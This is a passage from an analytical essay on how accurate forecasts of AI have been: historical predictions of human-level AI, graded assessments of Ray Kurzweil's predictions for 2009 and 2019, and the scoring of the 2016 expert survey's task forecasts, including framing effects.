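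The mix of forecasters also changed. The early predictions came from seven AI researchers, eight futurists and three others, with no AGI researchers. The median likely-by date was 1988 for the early AI researchers and 2031 for the early futurists, partly because most of those AI researchers were writing much earlier. After 2000, AGI researchers supplied many of the near dates and other AI researchers many of the distant ones, so similar totals can hide changes within a profession.

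All six predictions from before 1980 fell below the edited list's median distance of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64. This is some evidence of early optimism, but AI Impacts had no reason to single out 1980 before seeing the data, and six public statements may not represent what researchers thought at the time.

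### Michie's survey of 1972

The survey Michie published in 1973 is the best check on those six statements. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his paper gives little detail about how the survey was conducted. Grace counts 63 respondents rather than 67, which is still about ten times the number of early statements in the edited list. The respondents' median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

AI Impacts compared Michie's survey with ten taken since 2005 and found that its median prediction was the third most distant of the eleven. The medians in the later surveys were commonly 20 to 40 years away.

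The comparison is less exact because Michie's respondents could choose 20 or 50 years but apparently nothing in between. Someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. If enough people did so, the true median was about the same as in modern surveys. Even then, the 1972 respondents would be no more optimistic than modern ones, and clearly less optimistic than the six people who had published early dates.

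The survey also shows that a forecasting record can change as time passes, even though the respondents' judgement hasn't. When Grace wrote in January 2015, only the answers of 20 years or less had missed, and almost three quarters of all answers were still open. The 50-year answers expired at the end of 2022, which raised the share that had proved too early from 27% to 59%.

### Public statements and surveys

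The contrast between Michie's respondents and the early writers raises the possibility that people who publish a date are unusually optimistic. One reason is that writers prefer to say something surprising. Another is that people who expect human-level AI in ten years have more cause to warn or excite the public than those who expect it in a hundred. Also, someone writing a book about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not if they expect it in 2080.

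These effects are weaker in surveys, because people usually answer anonymously and agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar kinds of people.

| Survey | Median date in similar people's statements | Median date in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, 2011–2012 (AI researchers) | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
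| Kruel interviews, 2011–2012 (AGI researchers) | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein, 2007 | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements. The four numerical differences average just under ten years, but the average falls below six if the three surveys that fell within the range are counted as zero.

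The largest difference, between Bainbridge's survey and the "others", is also the least reliable. There were only six "others" after 2000, and AI Impacts uses a median of 2062 for them here but gives 2101 in its table of group medians. With 2101, the survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements. The Kruel interviews are also counted on both sides of the comparison, as surveys and as statements. A decade seems high as an estimate of the difference, and AI Impacts elsewhere gives a smaller figure. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) describes the median of 2042 for statements since 2000 as in line with recent surveys, which mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050.

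Armstrong and Sotala also found later predicted dates in surveys than in statements. But AI Impacts points out that they compared statements mostly from recent decades with survey answers entirely from the early 1970s. Their result therefore combines the difference between surveys and statements with any change in predictions over forty years.

In both kinds of source, people may be predicting different events. Grace found that "human-level AI" could mean a near-perfect copy of a person or software that undercuts human workers without resembling them, and that some people required it to be conscious. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives two answers from the Kruel interviews that a brief survey would have recorded as dates for the same event. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind, though its behaviour and abilities might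 differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

This weakens the 2012 argument that wide gaps between predictions prove large errors, because that argument holds only if the forecasters were predicting the same thing. If the machine Wang meant arrives decades before the one Nilsson meant, two widely separated dates could both be correct.

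### Why failed predictions are a poor sample

Armstrong and Sotala drew an inference from the similar distances of the failed predictions and the full collection. AI Impacts also rejects this inference, because of the selection problem described earlier. Its argument uses a hypothetical history, which is easy to work through if the predictions are scored in 2012.

Suppose that four groups of three people forecast when human-level AI will arrive, one group each in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. In each group, one person predicts it in 10 years, another in 20 and the third in 30. By 2012, it has not arrived.

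| Forecast date | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead | Share failed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 100% |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: open | 67% |
| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: open | 2030: open | 33% |
| 2010 | 2020: open | 2030: open | 2040: open | 0% |
| Failures | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All four groups forecast in the same way, yet their failure rates range from 100% to 0%. The failed forecasts also have shorter distances than the forecasts as a whole, with 10-year forecasts making up half of the failures but only a third of the total. So when people's forecasting habits stay the same, the failures should differ from the full collection.

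The failed predictions can match the full collection only if the later forecasters behaved differently. The failures in the table are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 for predictions of 10, 20 and 30 years. If the first three groups stay the same, the full collection has that ratio only when the 2010 group includes at least six people who say 10 years and three who say 20, with nobody saying 30 in the smallest such group. In this example, the match would be a sign that forecasters' habits had changed, although Armstrong and Sotala took it as a sign that they had not.

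The problem would disappear if the groups of forecasts were made a hundred years apart, because every predicted date in one group would have passed before the next group was made. In the actual data, the predicted dates were typically about twenty years away, and the gaps between forecast dates were also about twenty years, so the effect could be large.

Fifteen failures are too few to show that recent forecasters thought differently, either. The ratio in the table would give about 8, 5 and 2 failures at the three distances, compared with 5, 5 and 5 for an even split, and nobody could reliably tell those patterns apart by looking at a graph. AI Impacts' direct comparison of predictions made before and after 2000 avoids this selection problem, and it suggests that the two groups had similar habits. It gives the 2012 conclusion some support, but much less than the paper's "uncanny similarity"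 seemed to.

### How strongly predictions cluster around 20 years

Armstrong and Sotala had compared the cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead with an even spread over 50 years. That standard is rather artificial, because it allows no prediction beyond 50 years and treats the 49th year as equally likely as the first. A more natural standard assumes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived.

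If the median wait is 30 years, that yearly chance is about 2.3%. The probability that the event has not happened after *t* years is 2 to the power −*t*/30, which is 50% after 30 years and 25% after 60. The probability that it happens between 15 and 25 years ahead is the probability that it has not happened after 15 years minus the probability that it has not happened after 25, or 71% − 56% = 15%. The same method gives 23% for between 10 and 25 years ahead, and 18% for more than 75 years ahead.

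| Distance | Constant yearly chance, 30-year median | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 25 years | 15% | 36% of the original 95 |
| 10 to 25 years | 23% | 36% of the edited list |
| More than 75 years | 18% | 22% of the edited list |

The original collection has more than twice the expected share of predictions in the narrow ten-year band. The choice of a 30-year median doesn't explain the excess, because no constant yearly chance of arrival would put more than 19% of arrivals in those ten years.

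The predictions cluster much less tightly in the edited list, where a 15-year band holds the same share that a ten-year band held before. Removing duplicates may have contributed, as may dropping the midpoint rule. Distant predictions are about as common as a constant chance would imply.

The edited figures still show more predictions than expected between 10 and 25 years ahead. If the figures rest on 58 predictions, as the percentages suggest, about 13 should fall in that band, and 21 did. Chance would produce an excess that large about 2% of the time if the predictions were independent and Armstrong had picked the band in advance. But the predictions were not independent, because forecasters read one another and many of the predictions came from a single series of interviews, and Armstrong chose the band after seeing the graph.

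Even a genuine cluster would not prove that forecasters were biased. The calculation treats the predictions as random draws from the possible arrival dates, but forecasters are more likely to name a date near the middle of what they consider possible. If they all accepted the same constant chance and named the median, they would all say 30 years. AI Impacts sees weak evidence of a tendency to predict about 20 years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes it.

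### When an unchanging distance is reasonable

If human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, forecasters should always place it the same number of years away. People often mock AI forecasters for this habit, which is known as Platt's law. For example, a forecaster with a 30-year median in 1980 should predict 2010. If 2010 comes without human-level AI, the chance for each following year is unchanged, so the forecaster should now predict 2040. The median wait stays at 30 years, and the date shift is 1.

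Past failures are weak evidence against such a forecaster. Someone who had held this view since 1950 would have given a 24% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2012. If they had named their median date every year, more than thirty of their predictions would have failed by then, all because of a single, only moderately long wait. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed, so it treats the similarity of old and new predictions as only limited evidence against their accuracy.

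Keeping the distance fixed requires confidence in the yearly chance. Someone unsure of it should lower their estimate after each year without success. Suppose they start by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* years without success, the probability of at least *t* more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *t* + 1), which follows from Laplace's rule of succession. This equals one half when *t* is *n* + 1, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the time already waited.

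The two rules give very different forecasts if the count starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. (The extra year is left out below.)

| Forecast date | Constant chance with a 30-year median | Median wait equal to the time since 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1996 | 1976 |
| 1986 | 2016 | 2016 |
| 2006 | 2036 | 2056 |
| 2026 | 2056 | 2096 |

Under the second rule, the distance grows by a year every year, so the date shift is 2. I. J. Good's forecasts of 1962 and 1970 moved at that rate, though two dates are hardly enough to show that he reasoned this way. The six predictions from before 1980, all less than 30 years ahead, also roughly fit the rule. The later ones don't, because the rule gives distances of 44 to 56 years for predictions made between 2000 and 2012, while the median likely-by date of 2042 was only 30 to 42 years away.

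Open Philanthropy's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* starts from several possible probability distributions and reweights them to reflect the failure to develop AGI so far. Forecasters who also follow the research may see progress that justifies a shorter wait. If the predicted wait stays the same for decades, the lack of success and the research progress may have cancelled out, or forecasters may have ignored both. Their stated reasons might distinguish the two explanations, but Grace looked for reasoning behind the predictions and found only a little. She guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

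## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and for 2019

The 95 predictions of human-level AI came from many people writing at different times. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and computer engineer who has worked on speech and text recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Because the forecaster and the forecast date are the same for every target year, these predictions allow a more controlled comparison of accuracy over different time spans. Most of them describe the computers people would own and how they would use them to learn, travel, work and fight wars, and few concern human-level AI.

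### Two panels of volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the 95 predictions with Sotala, organised volunteers to grade both the 2009 and the 2019 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order and stopped when they liked, which produced 531 grades. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, about a third of the total, but weighting the volunteers equally made very little difference to the results.

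A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, contains Armstrong's instructions, which were strict about wording but lenient about time. Volunteers had to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They had to decide for themselves what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant, and could not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. A trivial prediction such as "Computers will get faster" would count as true. So would anything that came true by 2011, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format.

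For the second assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. Thirty-four people gave a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the percentages from Armstrong's chart.

| Target year | True | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Weakly false | False |
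|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (nine volunteers) | 27% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| 2019 (34 volunteers) | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

The share of grades that were "true" or "weakly true" fell from 42% for the 2009 predictions to 24% for the 2019 predictions. The share of "cannot decide" grades barely changed, so the 2019 predictions were probably no vaguer than the 2009 ones.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from differences in grading. The 2009 predictions had two years' grace, whereas the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required a statement to be true in 2019 itself. The longer-range predictions therefore had the stricter deadline, although graders often allow more leeway for longer-range forecasts.

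The choice of graders also matters. Volunteers on Youtopia, a website where people earn points for good works, separately graded almost all of the 2009 statements and found 30% at least weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their results are less reliable than those of the nine graders because they could choose which statements to grade. Still, the two groups' results for the same predictions differed by 12 percentage points, two-thirds the size of the 18-point gap between the target years.

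### Agreement among the 2019 graders

Armstrong measured disagreement about each 2019 statement by the standard deviation of its grades. This is 0 if everyone gave the same grade and reaches its maximum of 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, about the same as if half the volunteers had chosen "false" and half "cannot decide".

The volunteers agreed completely on five statements, all of which they graded false. These were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing."

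The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." The second best, at 1.4, was that people would use very strong encryption but privacy would remain a major issue, with databases recording almost everything a person did. Armstrong argues that both predictions were less obvious in 1999 than they look now.

Volunteers disagreed most about the prediction that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", for which their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. The answer depends on which students it means and how one interprets "rarely". More than 46% chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. One reader objected that this was hardly a prediction, since scientists already knew it in 1999.

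### Kurzweil's own grades

Kurzweil rated the 2009 set very differently. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a success rate of 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* summarises an earlier review in which he counted 108 predictions from the book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

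The harshest published assessment is *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu, 2022), in which the programmer Dan Luu judged only 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate (7%) to be correct. He took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that covers several of Kurzweil's books and target dates, so his figure and Kurzweil's 86% describe different sets of predictions.

| Grader | Predictions | Fully right | Right, including partial credit, near misses or doubtful cases |
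|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier review | 108 for 2009 | 82% | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 review | 147 for 2009 | 78% | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 27% | 42% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 12% | 24% |
| Luu | 59 for several dates (62 with doubtful cases) | 7% | 11% |

### Why the grades differ

Near misses explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and that of the nine volunteers. The 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct" add only 8 percentage points to his score, and the volunteers had already allowed two extra years. Partial credit doesn't explain the gap either, because if "weakly true" counts as wrong, the share the volunteers judged correct falls to 27%, while Kurzweil still considers 78% of his predictions entirely correct.

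Most of the difference seems to come from how people interpret the wording. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he marks this as correct because he counts music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He also marks as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing music players worn on sleeves and jackets with pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 could reasonably have expected more, and Armstrong told his volunteers to judge the predictions by what such a reader would have understood.

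Kurzweil has a better case where the facts are obscure. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and he points out that manufacturers already used vertical stacking in most image sensors. A volunteer who didn't know this might have graded the prediction false. One reader of the 2013 results suggested testing for such mistakes by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again.

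The number of predictions also depends on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one review and 147 in the other, while Armstrong counted 172 in his first assessment of the same book. One volunteer reported grading "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. If Armstrong had treated the two as one prediction, the second would not have counted as a separate success.

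Luu treats a compound claim as wrong if any part is wrong. Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes ranging from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books. He calls this prediction essentially correct, but Luu rejects the Wikipedia version of it because only the book-sized computers existed. A grader who split it into four claims, one for each size, would have counted one success and three failures.

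Splitting can also lower a score. If four sentences all depend on a technology that never arrives, scoring them separately counts one mistake four times. For example, a single wrong expectation about virtual reality could have made many of the statements about it false. The 105 statements about 2019 therefore amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

Paraphrasing a prediction can also change its grade. The volunteers gave the statement about encryption and privacy their second-best average grade. The Wikipedia list combines the same ideas with a claim that cameras monitor public places and workplaces everywhere and that all actions are permanently recorded. Luu rejected the whole entry because the claim about monitoring holds only in some places. Similarly, the volunteers were divided over whether a student's lack of a computer was rarely an issue, but Luu could more easily judge the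 paraphrase "All students have access to computers", which he marked wrong.

Luu also disputes the usual reading of the volunteers' results. He argues against adding up all the grades, since some volunteers skipped statements. Instead, he averages the grades for each 2019 statement. He finds that only 3 of the 105 statements average closer to "true" than to "weakly true", while 32 average 4.5 or more, which he counts as "false".

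His objection is weak for the 2019 set, because the 24 people who graded every statement supplied 82% of the grades. Armstrong also found that leaving out the four people who skipped around did not change the percentages. Averaging, however, hides majority verdicts. If 80% of volunteers call a statement true and 20% call it false, its average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu's method therefore reduces the share of "false" as well, from 52% of grades to 30% of statements.

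### Kurzweil's record compared with other famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues made Kurzweil one of five case studies in their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions. They consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, though they acknowledge that hindsight makes it hard to tell which ones were obvious in 1999. They are much less impressed by his self-assessment, which they take as a sign that he uses feedback poorly. They would trust his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, more than his personal judgement.

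Two of their other cases show how hard it is to identify a reliable forecaster in advance. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were experts with a well-organised plan and a history of turning difficult problems into workable models, but they greatly underestimated how hard the tasks would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no expertise in AI when he compared the field to alchemy in 1965, but he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He was too pessimistic, however, in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limit. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, on the evidence available at the time, people should have expected the Dartmouth group to be more accurate than Dreyfus.

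(The remaining cases are John Searle's argument that a program could converse in Chinese without understanding it, and Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Neither sets a date that anyone could check.)

Luu has less confidence in Kurzweil's model. He says that engineers in the late 1990s already expected shrinking transistors to stop bringing the usual speed gains, and that undergraduate courses taught this. In his view, Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the reasons for it.

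Luu's clearest example is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil expected gains to pass one year per year by 2029. His predicted date had moved 18 years later, from 2011 to 2029, over a period of 15 years, which is a date shift of 1.2.

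### Longer distance or bolder claims?

The lower score for 2019 might mean that predicting 20 years ahead is harder than predicting 10. But Kurzweil also predicted much more change by 2019, as the Wikipedia list shows.

| Subject | By 2009 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Disappearing | Almost completely gone |
| Reading | Most books read on screens | Paper books and documents almost obsolete |
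| Driving | Driverless cars in use, mostly on highways | Computers do most of the driving, and nobody may drive unassisted on highways |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms | Growing interest | Wide use |

In these examples, the 2019 prediction extends the 2009 one. If progress by 2009 was slower than Kurzweil expected, it had to speed up afterwards for the 2019 prediction to come true on time. The later predictions are therefore both more distant and more ambitious, and comparing the overall scores for the two years can't separate the effects of distance and ambition on accuracy.

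The two best-graded predictions for 2019 were both that an existing problem would continue. The predictions Luu accepted also tended to be dull, such as continued economic growth and widespread use of cochlear implants, which were already slowly becoming more common in 1999. These predictions were made 20 years ahead, as were the failed ones about virtual reality, so the amount of change a prediction required probably mattered more than the number of years.

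That conclusion is tentative because nobody measured how bold each statement was. Armstrong told both panels to ignore triviality, so a safe prediction could get the same grade as a bold one. A better test would be to have people rate each statement's boldness without knowing how it turned out, then compare the accuracy of equally bold statements about 2009 and 2019.

### Predictions that come true late

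Another way to separate distance from boldness is to grade the same statements again later. Some readers thought that most of the 2009 predictions had come true by 2019, though they relied on an online discussion rather than a repeat of the volunteers' assessment. If they were right, there are at least two possible explanations. Kurzweil may be about ten years too early at any distance, in which case most of the 2019 predictions should be true in 2029. Or his error may grow with distance because everything takes twice as long as he expects, in which case they should be true in 2039.

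One reader gave the first explanation a 15% chance and the second 25%. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, but thought it would be interesting to grade the predictions again in 2029 and 2039. As of October 2026, no one seems to have regraded all 105 statements, so there is no reliable count of how many failed predictions have since come true.

The delays in individual cases vary widely, and some depend on the grader. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he notes that IBM planned to have one running in 2012, three years late. He also predicted telephones that translate speech. By his account they arrived in 2009, when the first apps became popular, but Luu still considered their translations poor in 2022. Luu rejected the claim that computers would be producing original work in all the arts by 2019. The claim is much easier to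 defend in 2026, which would make it up to seven years late. By contrast, computers still do not do most of the driving, and carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon chips.

Some predictions come true only for a while. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. Both arguably came true in 2020, one year late, because of the pandemic, but much of this activity later returned to offices and classrooms. Armstrong had told his volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19.

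Armstrong notes that most of Kurzweil's predictions, once true, will probably stay true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise as his predictions age if graders count those that come true late, even though the forecasts have not improved. The forecasts of human-level AI show the opposite, because more of them fail as their dates pass. Graders who compare old and new predictions have to decide in advance how much lateness to allow.

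Kurzweil argues that predictions should be allowed to miss their dates by a few years. His example is his 2002 bet of $20,000 with Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made about the future, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. In that case Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil says his vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expect success to take centuries, if it comes at all.

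In 2010, Kurzweil marked 12 predictions as essentially correct because he expected them to come true within about two years. This is a fair way to compare two broad views of the future, but a poor way to judge the accuracy of a predicted date, because it relies on a new forecast. Waiting to record how late each prediction was would be more informative.

As of October 2026, the deadline for the Turing test bet is about three years away, so the prediction cannot have failed yet. It could succeed early, but only if a program passes the test under the detailed rules that Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated. Fooling people in casual conversation would not be enough.

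## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its repeats

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were both bolder and more distant than his predictions for 2009, so his record can't show the effect of distance alone. A survey that repeats the same questions can show this effect better, because it collects forecasts of the same task made at different dates. The longest such series began in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported its first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016.

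### Thirty-two tasks

The survey asked about human-level AI, whole occupations and 32 narrower tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of each task. The tasks include folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker, writing a history essay that would get high marks at school, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

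Each researcher saw four tasks chosen at random. Some researchers estimated the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any wanted to.

Although 352 people took part, only 24 to 52 of them considered each task, and only some of those gave dates. The median date for a task is therefore based on a few dozen people at most.

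### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median dates in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the definition of "feasible", he treated any task that a laboratory had publicly done by then as feasible a year earlier, 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks met this criterion, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

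| Median date for a 50% chance | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Examples done | Examples not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 | Poker, simple factual questions | StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 | None | Translation, telephone banking |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 | Simple Python programs, transcribing speech | Lego, a top-40 song |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 0 | None | Putnam competition, a bestselling novel |

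The researchers had expected about nine tasks to be achieved within 5.5 years. Levermore got this figure by estimating the probability that each set of dates implied for that point and adding up the probabilities. The total was close to the actual number, but it could have been close even if the researchers were wrong about which tasks would come first.

To calculate a Brier score, he used a cruder method and rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had given. A task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years counted as 10% at 5.5 years. This put 24 tasks at 10% (including four that had not yet reached their 10% date), seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%.

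Of the 24 tasks at 10%, six had been achieved, and each added 0.81 to the total. The other 18 added 0.01 each. The seven tasks at 50% added 0.25 each, and poker added 0.01. The total is 6.80, an average of 0.21 over the 32 tasks.

Over 70% of that error came from the six tasks that arrived early, all with median forecasts of exactly ten years. The misses on StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry did not change the error, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved.

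### What a score of 0.21 is worth

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. But giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, because 10 of the 32 tasks (31%) happened and 0.31 × 0.69 is 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, but the researchers' own probabilities averaged about 29%. Giving every task that figure would have scored 0.22, so their opinions about which tasks were easier made almost no difference to the score.

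A few verdicts can also change the result. Levermore at first counted StarCraft as done and a clear explanation of a computer's game moves as not done, then reversed both verdicts. The number of tasks done stayed at 10, but the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The explanation task, which the researchers had given a 10% chance, caused the whole change. They had given StarCraft a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the task is done.

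The school essay is another close call. Levermore marked it as not done, but Alexander, in the *Asterisk* magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted it as done in 2023. If Levermore had agreed, the researchers' score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from giving every task the same percentage, chosen in hindsight.

Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the survey in 2019, were stricter. They counted only two tasks as done by January 2022, poker and the full set of Atari games, whereas the 2016 respondents had expected 3.92. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. Alexander dated four tasks to before 2022, and his list doesn't include the Atari games.

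Levermore's reading of "feasible" may also make the researchers look more optimistic than they were. If no well-funded laboratory tried hard to win at Angry Birds, winning could have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. He acknowledged that his count was probably too low for this reason, and that laboratories might have kept some results private.

He then tested whether different forecasts would have done better. In one version he made every date 1.5 times as far away, in another he made every date 1.5 times closer, and in a third he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. The table compares his scores with scores that avoid rounding by assuming each probability rose in a straight line between the dates the researchers gave.

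| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Dates 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Actual dates | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Dates 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.27 on average |

(Levermore gives both 0.26 and 0.27 for the more distant dates.) The actual dates do best with or without rounding, but their lead over the more distant dates almost disappears without it. Thirteen tasks had 10% dates of exactly five years, just inside the 5.5-year limit. Making those dates 1.5 times as distant moved them to 7.5 years, and if rounding then drops those forecasts from 10% to zero, the result is Levermore's score of 0.27.

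The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single random draw, and it was worse than the average of 0.27 that shuffles would get under Levermore's rounding rule. About one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the researchers, so their score is weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. His comparison suggests that text generation and programming advanced faster than they expected, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

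He concluded that the results should make people slightly more willing to trust the researchers' other dates. That seems right for forecasts of the overall pace of progress, but the results may not justify even slightly more trust in forecasts of the order in which tasks would arrive.

### Asking for dates and asking for probabilities

Alexander was far more impressed by the 2016 forecasts. He found that the median dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six others, and he took this as a sign that the researchers were not biased in either direction. He found only one task, Angry Birds, that had missed its 90% date, but only three of the 32 tasks had 90% dates that had passed by early 2023.

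His most striking example was writing a school essay. He judged that AI succeeded at this in 2023, the year by which the median researcher had given it an even chance.

The 2023 forecast, which was exactly right, comes only from researchers who were asked for dates. Those who were asked for probabilities gave the essay only a 25% chance by 2026. Grace and colleagues combined both groups and reported 2026 as the date of an even chance, which was about three years too late.

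Psychologists call this a framing effect, where two questions with the same meaning get different answers. AI Impacts reports that people consistently expected later dates when asked for probabilities. Levermore looked at ten tasks and thought this pattern was common but not consistent. The 15 tasks with median dates of exactly ten years allow a fuller check, because the group asked for probabilities should have given a median of 50% at ten years. Its median was lower for seven tasks (27.5% for a top-40 song), exactly 50% for five and higher for three.

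Different ways of combining the same answers can move a forecast date by years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define the curves, partly because extreme answers affect a median less. The table shows the dates each method gives for the 2016 survey.

| Task | Median of the dates given | Grace and colleagues' combined date | Zhang and colleagues' combined date |
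|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Winning at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Winning at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 |
| Writing a bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |

An AI system called Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019. Depending on the column, the 2016 forecast was right, less than a year too late or about two years too late. The choice of column matters more for the Atari games. Zhang and colleagues say an AI system reached the Atari milestone in March 2020, which makes the 2016 forecast from five to more than 13 years too late.

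### Two questions about human-level AI

Framing had its largest effect on forecasts of human-level AI. Most researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 for tasks and by 2138 for occupations, 77 years later.

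The order of these dates is also illogical. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do all tasks could also do all occupations, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

The occupations question came at the end of a list, after respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion on human-level AI and made one up on the spot, so that small changes in wording had large effects on their answers. Many of them worked on narrow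 technical problems and may never have considered the question in those terms.

The gap has narrowed but not closed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the fourth round of the series, which asked both questions again in December 2024. The dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year difference. It is about three times the 19 years by which the date for all tasks moved between 2016 and 2024, so a reader who compares two surveys with different wording could easily mistake a framing effect for a change of opinion.

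### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

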